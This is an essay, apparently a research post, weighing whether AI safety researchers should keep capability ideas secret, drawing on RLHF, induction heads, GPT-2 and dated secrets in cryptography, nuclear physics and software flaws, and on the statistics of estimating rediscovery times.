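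Three years later, after OpenAI, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models that write out their thoughts, a reader returned to the announcement to congratulate Soares on his prediction, but did not think the new models came from training on texts of this kind. DeepSeek's published work supports this view, since its model R1-Zero learned to reason at length from the scores its answers received. Developers had also trained earlier models on written-out reasoning, but most of it was produced by other models, which is far cheaper than paying people to write it.

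MIRI, a well-known safety organisation, publicly described a capability idea, said that it might work and offered money for the data. There is no sign that this helped anyone build a reasoning model sooner. Keeping quiet would probably have gained no time, as Gao's view of untested ideas implies.

### Learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the strongest example for people who think safety researchers have sped up AI by publishing. Christiano, then at OpenAI, published an influential version in 2017 with colleagues there and at DeepMind. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give each attempt a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B is e^r(A)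 / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). The system then practises until its attempts get high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

From 2019, OpenAI's safety researchers applied the method to language models. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In early 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, which answered the question instead. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release.

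During the 2024 debate over Leake's appeal, one commenter cited this history to argue that even a small amount of safety research can greatly advance capabilities, because RLHF had let OpenAI turn its odd text predictors into a generally useful product. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a broader argument. He distinguishes making an AI safe from making it do what its user wants in the short term. He thinks progress on the second mostly makes the world slightly worse, because developers use it to build dangerous systems faster and the profits attract more investment, while the product's price does not include the risk to everyone else.

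In January 2023, Christiano defended his work by arguing that RLHF had not yet been very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other simple fixes also help a lot. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought this would also make it more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. In general, he expected safety research to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed up that progress. He added that without RLHF, people would have underestimated their models for longer and then seen a more sudden jump.

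OpenAI's products support his first point. For most of 2022, the best general-purpose language model OpenAI sold was text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people had written or given the highest rating, without reinforcement learning. Google had shown in 2021 that a model follows instructions much better after ordinary training on many tasks phrased as instructions. The field could therefore build a usable assistant without RLHF, though perhaps a less polished one.

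Earlier work is also evidence that someone else would have found the method. Computer scientists had trained simple agents on people's approval or disapproval by 2009, and on comparisons between pairs of attempts by 2011. The 2017 paper was a real advance because it made such methods work with large neural networks and far less human effort, but others were already working on the problem.

If Christiano and his colleagues had kept the method private in 2017, they might have delayed the first successful chatbot by about five months, by a rough calculation. This assumes that others would have found the method at a rate of 0.5 a year, for an average wait of two years. The method had little commercial value before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so only a delay beyond that date would have mattered to the chatbot business. The chance that the method would still have been secret after three years is e^(−1.5),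 or 22%. Multiplying that by a further average wait of two years gives the expected delay of about five months. The delay would have been shorter if imitation could have achieved most of the same result.

The rate is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the unusual position of OpenAI's safety researchers. They worked beside the people building GPT-3 and could turn a research method into a product without persuading another company. If they had worked on something else, it might have been some time before anyone applied the method at that scale, even with the 2017 paper in public. Their presence at OpenAI may have sped up its products more than their publications did.

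Greenblatt thought the safety community was so small that it could speed up the field by less than 10% even if it tried. This argument has the same problem. For RLHF to be an exception, research aimed at safety would have to be better at making AI profitable than research aimed at profit, which he doubted.

This is convincing as an average, but it can't rule out a single lucky idea, and the safety researchers who developed RLHF were studying a question that most commercial researchers had neglected. Greenblatt also conceded it was plausible that people worried about safety had advanced AI substantially by working directly on capabilities. Dario Amodei, for example, took part in the 2017 work on human feedback, helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic. Such direct work on capabilities may matter more than RLHF, and rules about publishing safety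 research would not have prevented it.

Another commenter replied that RLHF weakens models, since models without it can play chess very well. This may be true of some abilities, but those who blame RLHF for the boom argue that it made language models easy to use, and that customers paid for this even if the models got worse at some tasks.

RLHF probably brought forward the arrival of popular chatbots by some months and that of advanced AI by less. No one can show that any other idea from safety research had as large an effect.

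### Induction heads and H3

Anthropic's research on *induction heads* gave other researchers a tool for designing a new kind of model, as their citations show. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, the head helps the model to write "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Anthropic described these heads in December 2021, and in March 2022 it presented evidence that they account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

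Nine months later Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published a design called H3. Most language models compare each new word with every earlier one, a mechanism called *attention* that takes a great deal of computation for long texts. H3 belongs to a family called *state space models*, which instead carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier words. Such models needed less computation but were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why they were worse.

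The paper used two small tests. In the first, based on Anthropic's work, a model reads a string of random symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must give the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, *associative recall*, the model reads pairs of symbols, is then shown one symbol, and must give its partner.

| Model | Induction test | Associative recall |
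|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 36% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces, another one | 7% | 78% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| A model with attention | 100% | 100% |

The tests showed that the older designs had trouble remembering a particular symbol and comparing symbols across a text. Fu and colleagues built H3 to do both, and it came close to matching a model with attention on ordinary English. So H3 drew on Anthropic's interpretability research, as did later designs. Albert Gu and Dao used a version of the same test on Mamba, which they published in 2023, and several companies have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

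If Anthropic had stayed silent, H3 would probably not have been delayed by much. Associative recall had been in the literature since at least 2016 and exposed the same weakness, though it showed a smaller gap. The researchers also knew already that state space models were behind in language and were looking for the reason. They got a sharper way to measure the problem from Anthropic, but they found the solution themselves. The case is a mild example of what Soares feared from interpretability, but it shows how quickly a finding about how models work can guide the design of new ones.

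### Evaluations, open models and the missing examples

Even a safety test can spread a capability idea. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a group called ARC Evals, now METR, tested whether the model could act autonomously, for instance by copying itself and acquiring money. OpenAI described the tests in a document it published with the model. Sixteen days later, a programmer released AutoGPT, which lets GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out. It became very popular.

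A forum commenter suggested that AutoGPT's creators got the idea from OpenAI's document, but guessed that this made a few weeks' difference at most. Many others were already building such things, the commenter argued, including the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. LangChain had been public since October 2022, which supports the guess. The commenter also thought that the benefits of the evaluations far outweighed this harm. In the wider dispute in 2023 over whether to discuss language model agents openly, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that he was not very worried about speeding them up either.

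EleutherAI's critics worried more about the data and models it gave away than about its ideas. Leahy's interviewer estimated the harm from these releases, using the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as the unit. He guessed with 80% confidence that the Pile, a collection of text that leading companies have used for training, had done between 0.1 and 0.4 units of harm. For GPT-J, an open language model that safety researchers also used, his range went from 0.4 units of harm to 0.2 of benefit. After he included other benefits, such as drawing engineers into alignment, his total ranged from one unit of harm to more than three of benefit. The range is too wide to settle much, and he admitted that adding up the ends of ranges is not how probability works. Leahy thought that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the only secret had been that such a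 model was possible.

Chan judged that very few capability insights, perhaps none, have come from alignment work. That looks roughly right if an insight means a new idea that improved leading models. H3 borrowed a test from alignment work, AutoGPT may have borrowed a suggestion, and RLHF is the only large exception that people regularly propose. Chan also argued that research aimed at one goal should normally advance that goal more than a neighbouring one. Anyone who thinks alignment work is at least somewhat useful should therefore not expect most of it to help capabilities more than alignment.

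He asked Leake for counterexamples. He thought a few clear ones would probably persuade the whole community to publish much less, so the benefit of naming them would outweigh the harm of drawing attention to them. If they were too dangerous to name, he suggested, a trusted third party could confirm that they exist without revealing them. The same arrangement would work for ideas that people are still withholding. They could give the third party a dated description of an idea, and the third party could later check whether and when others had published it.

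## Secrets outside AI safety whose rediscovery can be dated

Safety researchers have not provided dated descriptions of the ideas they kept private, but government archives sometimes contain such records for secrets in other fields. Once a secret agency releases its dated memos, anyone can compare those dates with the first publication by outsiders. Such comparisons are possible for several discoveries in cryptography and nuclear physics. In software security, researchers have measured how often someone else finds a flaw that its first finder kept secret.

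### Codes that the agencies had first

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. *Public-key cryptography* removes this need. The receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret report of January 1970 that such a system was possible, though he had no practical way to build one. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, he was intrigued by an American scheme, also classified, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it.

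*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) gave a practical method. The receiver picks two primes, P and Q, and announces only their product N. The sender raises each number in the message to the power N and transmits the remainder after dividing by N. Someone who knows P and Q can easily undo this, but an eavesdropper would first have to factor N, which is extremely hard if the primes are large. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), by Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, described another scheme, in which the message travels between the two parties three times. It works as if the sender sent a padlocked box, the receiver added a second padlock and returned it, and the sender removed the first padlock and sent the box back for the receiver to open.

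Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT circulated the RSA method, essentially the same as Cocks's. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997, according to the US government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The dates of the British work come from GCHQ's own files, but outside experts accept them.

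Outsiders took about six and a half years to catch up with Ellis, nearly three and a half to catch up with Cocks, and about two with Williamson. These gaps may reflect how few people were looking more than how hard the ideas were. Ellis's idea sat inside GCHQ for nearly four years before Cocks made it work, and Cocks later recalled that the solution took him about half an hour once a colleague had told him of the problem. Diffie and Hellman's first conference paper on the subject set many more people to work on the question in public, and RSA followed only about ten months later.

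Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies studied codes at the time, and Ellis was an unusual person to have inside one. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes him as brilliant but unpredictable and introverted. Even so, Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student, was working on the same problem in 1974 without knowing about Ellis or, at first, about Diffie and Hellman. If GCHQ had published in 1973, the public would have had the mathematics more than three years earlier. Everyday use might not have come much sooner, because it took off only when people began to shop on the web in the mid-1990s.

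The longest well-documented gap involves *differential cryptanalysis*, a method of breaking codes. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other civilian users, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but IBM did not explain some of the design choices. Coppersmith, who had been on the design team, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it.

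The attacker has two messages encrypted under the same unknown key and studies the difference between them, because the key cancels out of that difference. DES repeatedly combines the message with the key by an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For messages a and b and key k, the difference between a XOR k and b XOR k is a XOR b. DES then passes the bits through lookup tables that turn six bits into four. For one particular difference between the inputs to the first table, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of them occurs a quarter of the time. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following such likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher. The attack on the full DES still takes about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, because IBM chose the tables so carefully.

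Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in July 1990, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, 16 years after IBM had it. Sean Murphy also published the method that year. Outsiders had begun to catch up after about 14 years, since Biham and Shamir had been working on the method since 1988 and Bert den Boer published some of the same ideas that year.

All of them caught up within about two years, after more than a decade in which nobody had, probably because they had a new cipher to attack. Den Boer and Murphy were attacking FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL also prompted the first version of their attack. Everybody studied DES, but IBM had made it resistant, so a researcher who tried something similar on it would have seen little reason to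 continue. FEAL's designers did not know about the attack and left their cipher vulnerable. IBM's secret probably lasted so long partly because IBM had protected the cipher on which others were most likely to discover the attack.

The secret did not leak either, as far as anyone knows. Coppersmith names ten developers. If each had been 99% likely to keep quiet in any given year, the chance that all ten did so for 16 years would have been only 20%, even without counting the consultants and the NSA. People with careers in secret work may be more reliable than Conjecture assumed its staff to be.

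In cryptography, large agencies kept the secrets and a small open field had to rediscover them. A small AI safety group that hides an idea from thousands of capabilities researchers is in the reverse position, and should expect them to rediscover it much sooner, unless the idea is as far from their interests as Ellis's was.

### Neutrons in 1939 and graphite in 1940

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two or more new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from letters and cables.

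Szilard saw the neutrons on 3 March, in an experiment at Columbia University with Walter Zinn. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had found them too and published in mid-March, so this part of the secret lasted about two weeks. The exact number of neutrons per split mattered more. Columbia's physicists estimated it at about two, sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, and then asked the editor to delay them. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist there, disliked the delay but went along with the majority. Szilard's friends won promises of support from Britain and from a group in Washington. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would wait to print them.

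The French refused, and on 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), 37 days after Columbia had submitted its own papers. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

Joliot and his colleagues refused to join the secrecy pact because they believed in open science, wanted money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the same measurement, when only Columbia was, and Columbia had just offered to stay silent. A news release had also led them to believe, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced the main result. Researchers who publish because "someone else will anyway" may also be overestimating how many others are close to the same result. But the French were right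 that Columbia would have the result at nearly the same time, and one refusal among perhaps half a dozen laboratories was enough to end the plan. Far more groups would have to agree today.

By 1940 Europe was at war, and Szilard had more success. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In April, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value, 3.0 millibarns, which suggested that graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him. Weart suggests that keeping the result secret might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

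*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024, published in a history journal in 2025) disputes this account, citing captured German reports. In December 1939, four months before Fermi's measurement, Werner Heisenberg estimated from theory that carbon's absorption was 3.0 millibarns. Another German physicist calculated that a reactor could work if the absorption was no higher than 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the best graphite Siemens could supply and obtained a value of 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for pure carbon, which was borderline. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium.

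His graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle pointed this out in April 1941, and the German army acknowledged the impurity in its February 1942 review but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was also very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because its steelworks needed it. The Americans had the same trouble with boron until they found unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. They then gave graphite the highest priority in war production and raised the furnaces at the largest manufacturer from 2,400 to about 3,000°C. Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December 1942, 32 months after his measurement.

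On this account, publishing the measurement would have told Germany only what Heisenberg had already guessed, and Germany had no graphite to use it with. The case against Weart's version is strong, though it doesn't prove that the secret was worthless. Bothe could not compare his result with anyone else's. A low value from Fermi, whom physicists respected, might have led the Germans to look for purer carbon in 1940, before their shortages became so severe. Fermi's value would have been persuasive partly by luck, since his method made absorption look lower than it was. Even a working reactor might not have led to a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports the historian Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists did not think they could develop nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war.

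The people keeping the secret did not know how valuable it was either. In February 1941 Szilard himself thought heavy water or beryllium more promising than graphite.

In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. On 15 June, two physicists at Berkeley published a letter describing the first step of the process without noticing its connection with fission. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out in a secret German report that a reactor should produce a new element usable in weapons. Delaying Turner's paper therefore gained about two months at most, and possibly less because of the Berkeley letter.

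After that letter, Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks they were publishing almost nothing sensitive. The government took no part, but France was falling to the German army, and hardly anyone still doubted the danger.

### GPT-2 and its published recipe

AI has its own well-dated case, although it involves a finished model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. But it published a paper describing how GPT-2 worked. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did and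 to gain time for discussion.

Just over six months later, two master's students at Brown University released their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000 and stressed that the students had no earlier experience with language models. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from Seattle, and left most of its settings unchanged. They followed OpenAI's description to gather their own training text, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text and did not answer their questions, so they had to guess. Their model still did about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

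The six months are not a rediscovery time, because the students were copying. They knew what to build, roughly how to build it and that it would work, and they lacked only computing power and a few details. Someone who withholds an idea altogether leaves competitors with much more to do, so her secret should last longer than OpenAI's did if the field is equally interested.

Others could have released a copy sooner. By August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. One replicator, EleutherAI's Connor Leahy, then still a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). For some months, then, several groups showed the kind of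 shared restraint that Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. The Brown students ended it, arguing that releasing their work would do little harm because it was not unique, which is the argument Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse and admitted, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that determined people could copy such models. The delay did not slow the field, since Nvidia had already trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters by August.

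### Software flaws

Someone who finds a software flaw can keep it secret and use it to break into computers until someone else finds it and the manufacturer fixes it. Governments that hoard such flaws want to know how soon that will happen, and in 2017 two research teams tried to measure it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses records from a private group that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. The records cover more than 200 such programs from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws that the group was holding in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years. The average flaw stayed useful for 6.9 years.

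These results allow a rough test of the constant-rate model used earlier for ideas. If secrets last 6.9 years on average and end at a constant rate, a quarter should end within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6. Ablon and Bogart found 1.5 and 9.5 years. The model fits well apart from some extra early losses, as one would expect if a few flaws are much easier to find than the rest. The yearly rate of 5.76% implies a longer average wait, about 17 years. The two estimates probably differ because the yearly rate varied a lot and because flaws can also become public in other ways, such as when their finders disclose them.

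In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rediscovery rates in software makers' records. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by at least two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | – | 14% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | about 3.5% |
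| All four | more than 2,600 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the study gave a figure of 15 to 20%. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged mistakes in that version soon after its publication, in *What You See Is What You Get*. The first count had treated two reports of the same flaw as independent discoveries even when both came from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system.

The two studies differ by more than their figures of 5.76% and 12.7% suggest. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the manufacturer announced a repair, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. If a repair was announced after three months for a typical Chrome flaw, 10.8% would correspond to a rediscovery rate of about 0.46 a year and an average wait of about two years. The RAND figure for 90 days corresponds to a rate of 0.035 a year, about a thirteenth of the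 Chrome rate.

Much of the difference comes from who was searching. People who report flaws to Google often use the same tools, above all programs that feed software random data until it crashes, so they tend to find the same flaws. RAND's group searched more by hand and for different kinds of flaws. The manufacturers' records also contain only reported flaws, which are probably easier to find than the average secret one. RAND's method misses every rediscovery by someone who also keeps the flaw secret, because the flaw stays out of public view. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that RAND's sample is small and possibly unrepresentative, and that measuring how often flaws become public does not quite address what worries critics of hoarding them.

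Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws that leaked from the NSA's collection to a group called the Shadow Brokers. They caution that nobody knows how typical those five were.

Rediscoveries also come in clusters. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% happened within a month of the first report, though the short observation window inflates that share by cutting off later finds. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. A new tool, or sudden attention to one piece of software, can lead several people to the same discovery, much as FEAL did for cryptographers.

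All these data predate language models that could find serious flaws, so the rates may be badly out of date. People who run the same model on the same program should find many of the same flaws, as happened with the older automatic tools. Based on Barry's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity, anyone with a downloadable model may be able to find in six or seven months a flaw that only the best private model can find today.

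But better tools for finding flaws can also make the remaining secrets last longer, because the easy flaws are removed first and the rest are harder to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and repairing them makes it harder for attackers to discover more. An earlier simulation cited by Herr and colleagues gave a rediscovery rate of 9% for new software and less than 1% for mature, well-tested software. AI could therefore raise the rate sharply for a few years and leave fewer secrets, which would last very long.

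Of these cases, the private group RAND studied is most like a safety organisation with a few secret ideas, because it was small and many outsiders were searching the same software. Its secrets lasted for years. But large programs contain so many flaws that two searchers can easily find different ones, and good capability ideas are probably scarcer. A flaw also becomes useless to its finder once the manufacturer repairs it, whereas an idea about training stays useful to everyone who learns it.

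### Why some gaps were long

Put side by side, the gaps run from two weeks to 16 years.

| Secret | First known | Found or copied by others | Gap | A small group in a large open field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | March 1939 | 2 weeks | No, two equal rivals |
| A reactor can make plutonium | May 1940 | July 1940 | 2 months | Partly |
| Full-size GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months | No, a leading company |
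| RSA encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | No, the reverse |
| The idea of public keys | January 1970 | 1976 | 6.5 years | No, the reverse |
| Flaws held by RAND's group | 2002–2016 | Varied | 6.9 years on average | Yes |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14 to 16 years | No, the reverse |

The number of people looking explains part of this range, but it is hard to say how much. If a hundred times as many people had studied ciphers openly in the 1970s and 1980s, and their chances of finding differential cryptanalysis had grown in proportion, the 14-year wait would have shrunk to about seven weeks. If they had done only ten times the work, the ratio used for AI researchers in one of the earlier models, the wait would have been about 17 months. In the 1939 case, two laboratories were enough to end the secret in a fortnight, because both were making the same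 measurement.

Others were already working on the fission and GPT-2 problems because the questions were obvious. After the discovery of fission, any nuclear physicist could see that the number of neutrons it released mattered, and people trying to reproduce GPT-2 had a description of the model. By contrast, few people before 1976 had thought to ask whether strangers could exchange coded messages without sharing a key.

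Knowing that a secret exists helps others more if they also know what to look for. For years cryptographers knew that IBM was hiding its reasons for the design of DES, and they worked out several of its design rules from the published tables. But many suspected that the tables hid a weakness that would let the NSA read messages, when they actually hid a strength. OpenAI gained much more from the rumour about Anthropic's success in mathematics, because it already had a list of famous problems to try. A rumour that a safety group has "something about training" would be closer to the DES case, unless it also included a hint about which kind of training.

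How much a long gap matters depends on what it kept others from doing. While IBM and the NSA kept the attack secret, designers elsewhere went on making ciphers that were vulnerable to it, such as FEAL. Three years after Biham and Shamir's paper, Mitsuru Matsui published a related method, linear cryptanalysis, which works somewhat better against DES. The secrecy had probably held back a line of research. Germany did not learn of Fermi's graphite measurement during the war, but keeping it secret may have delayed nothing, because Germany lacked the coke to make use of it.

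## Why the evidence is hard to get

We can date the secrets of GCHQ and IBM only because people who knew them eventually explained what they had known and when. A capability idea that a safety researcher withheld usually comes to light only after someone else publishes it and the researcher says she had it earlier. The known cases therefore overrepresent ideas that others found quickly and omit those nobody else has found, which makes rediscovery look faster than it is. People are prouder of having been six years ahead than three weeks ahead, so they are more likely to report long leads. This offsets the bias a little, but the ideas that are still secret remain uncounted.

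### Twenty ideas after three years

Suppose safety researchers withheld 20 ideas three years ago. Others have since published 8 of them, after one year on average, and nobody has published the other 12. Someone who hears only about the 8 would underestimate how long ideas stay secret, because the other 12 have already stayed secret for three years. Statisticians call these 12 *censored observations*, cases whose outcome has not happened when the data are collected.

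If the rediscovery rate is constant, the right way to estimate the average wait is to divide the total time during which somebody could have rediscovered each idea by the number of rediscoveries. The 8 rediscovered ideas contribute 8 idea-years and the other 12 contribute 36, for a total of 44. Dividing by 8 rediscoveries gives an average wait of 5.5 years, or a rate of 0.18 a year. The estimate is rough because there were so few rediscoveries, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 13 years.

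The figure of 5.5 years may also be too high, because calculating it this way assumes that somebody would eventually publish all of the 12. Some of them may be wrong ideas that nobody will ever publish. These should not count, since hiding an idea that doesn't work delays nobody. If six of the 12 are wrong, 26 idea-years remain and the average wait is 3.3 years. If all 12 are wrong, the average is one year, and the person who heard only about the 8 happened to get the right answer.

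The dates of the rediscoveries give a hint about whether the ideas still secret are any good. Suppose a lab keeps 20 ideas secret, and others find five in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. Of the ideas still secret at the start of each year, they found 25%, then 13%, then 8%. The rate would fall like this if some of the ideas were wrong, in which case the 12 left are worthless. It would also fall if all the ideas were good but some were much harder to find, in which case the 12 include the secrets most worth keeping. Nine good ideas with an average wait of 1.4 years, plus eleven that nobody will ever publish, would fit the numbers slightly better than a constant rate of 0.18 a year for all 20. But eight rediscoveries are far too few to decide between these explanations.

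An idea can fail to match any later paper because it is too vague. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 research ideas about AI and compared them with 27,589 papers from the 30 months after June 2023. The model wrote half of the ideas using a search tool that retrieved earlier papers, and 81% of these matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the rest. Many of the unmatched ideas were grand but vague. One proposed a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI systems, and a second language model gave it 8 out of 10. Jiang adds that an unmatched idea isn't necessarily bad, since researchers may not have pursued it within 30 months, or the collection may not have included the matching paper.

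### Deciding what counts as a rediscovery

After a famous paper comes out, many older ideas look similar to it in hindsight. Someone who said in 2020 that language models should think before they answer could claim to have had the idea behind o1, even though they had done none of the work that made it succeed. Counting such loose matches as rediscoveries makes rediscovery look faster than it is.

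Jiang's results depend heavily on how similar an idea and a paper must be to count as a match. A program scored the similarity of each idea to each paper, and texts about AI nearly all scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Jiang counted scores of 0.96 or more as matches, but with a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matches some paper. In the constant-rate model, 42% of ideas reappearing within 30 months means an average wait of 4.6 years. If a looser threshold raised that share to 95%, the estimated wait for the same ideas would fall to ten months. Even 0.96 seems too loose for measuring rediscovery, because the ideas written with the search tool matched nine papers each on average, and those nine can hardly all contain the same idea. As Jiang acknowledges, the scores mainly reflect a shared topic.

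Having a language model read the papers brings a similar problem. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them, with those papers excluded from the search. The models' answers included 43 claims that an earlier paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of these were wrong. The models did much better when they had to answer yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied in that format, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether others have published her secret idea may therefore be told, wrongly, that they mostly have, and she also reveals the idea to the company that runs the chatbot. A partial remedy is to have the models check each cited paper separately, which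 led them to withdraw 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

Leaks also look like rediscoveries, as in the disputes over AI proofs in the autumn of 2026. If three of the eight ideas reappeared because of leaks, only five were rediscovered in the 44 idea-years, and the average wait for rediscovery rises from 5.5 to 8.8 years. The longer figure is the better estimate for a researcher who tells nobody, while the shorter one is closer for someone who shares her ideas as widely as the people in the example did. Leaks can go unnoticed even when everyone is honest, because an engineer who half remembers a remark from a party may believe the idea is her own.

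Secrecy inside companies has the opposite effect and makes ideas seem to stay hidden longer than they do. OpenAI's ten months of unannounced work on reasoning models are an example. If companies had found three of the 12 unseen ideas after a year on average and were using them quietly, there would be 11 discoveries in 38 idea-years, or an average wait of 3.5 years. This error may matter most, because keeping an idea private gains no more time once a leading company starts using it, even if no one ever publishes it.

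The table applies each correction separately to the same 20 ideas.

| Assumption | Rediscoveries | Idea-years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the 8 ideas that reappeared | 8 | 8 | 1 year |
| Count all 20 ideas | 8 | 44 | 5.5 years |
| 6 of the 12 unseen ideas don't work | 8 | 26 | 3.3 years |
| Companies secretly found 3 of the 12 | 11 | 38 | 3.5 years |
| 3 of the 8 reappeared through leaks | 5 | 44 | 8.8 years |
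| 3 of the 8 were only loosely similar | 5 | 50 | 10 years |

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The same 20 ideas can support an estimated wait of one year or of ten, depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

### Overconfidence without feedback

We could more easily tell whether the 12 unseen ideas are rare discoveries or mistakes if their finders had tested them. Millidge argues that secrecy discourages testing. Testing a capability idea is capabilities work, which many safety researchers disapprove of, and it takes time and engineering skill. A researcher who keeps her ideas private also never hears the objections that would show which ones are wrong, so she doesn't learn how often they fail.

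Millidge thinks social rewards make this worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea seems brilliant and responsible, and nobody can refute a claim about an idea they haven't seen. He compares this to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they could found a billion-dollar company but are too principled to exploit the workers. Some of them may be right, but a listener would be unwise to believe them. If Millidge is right, the safety community's secrets include many ideas that will stay unpublished for years because they don't work, which will make secrecy look effective.

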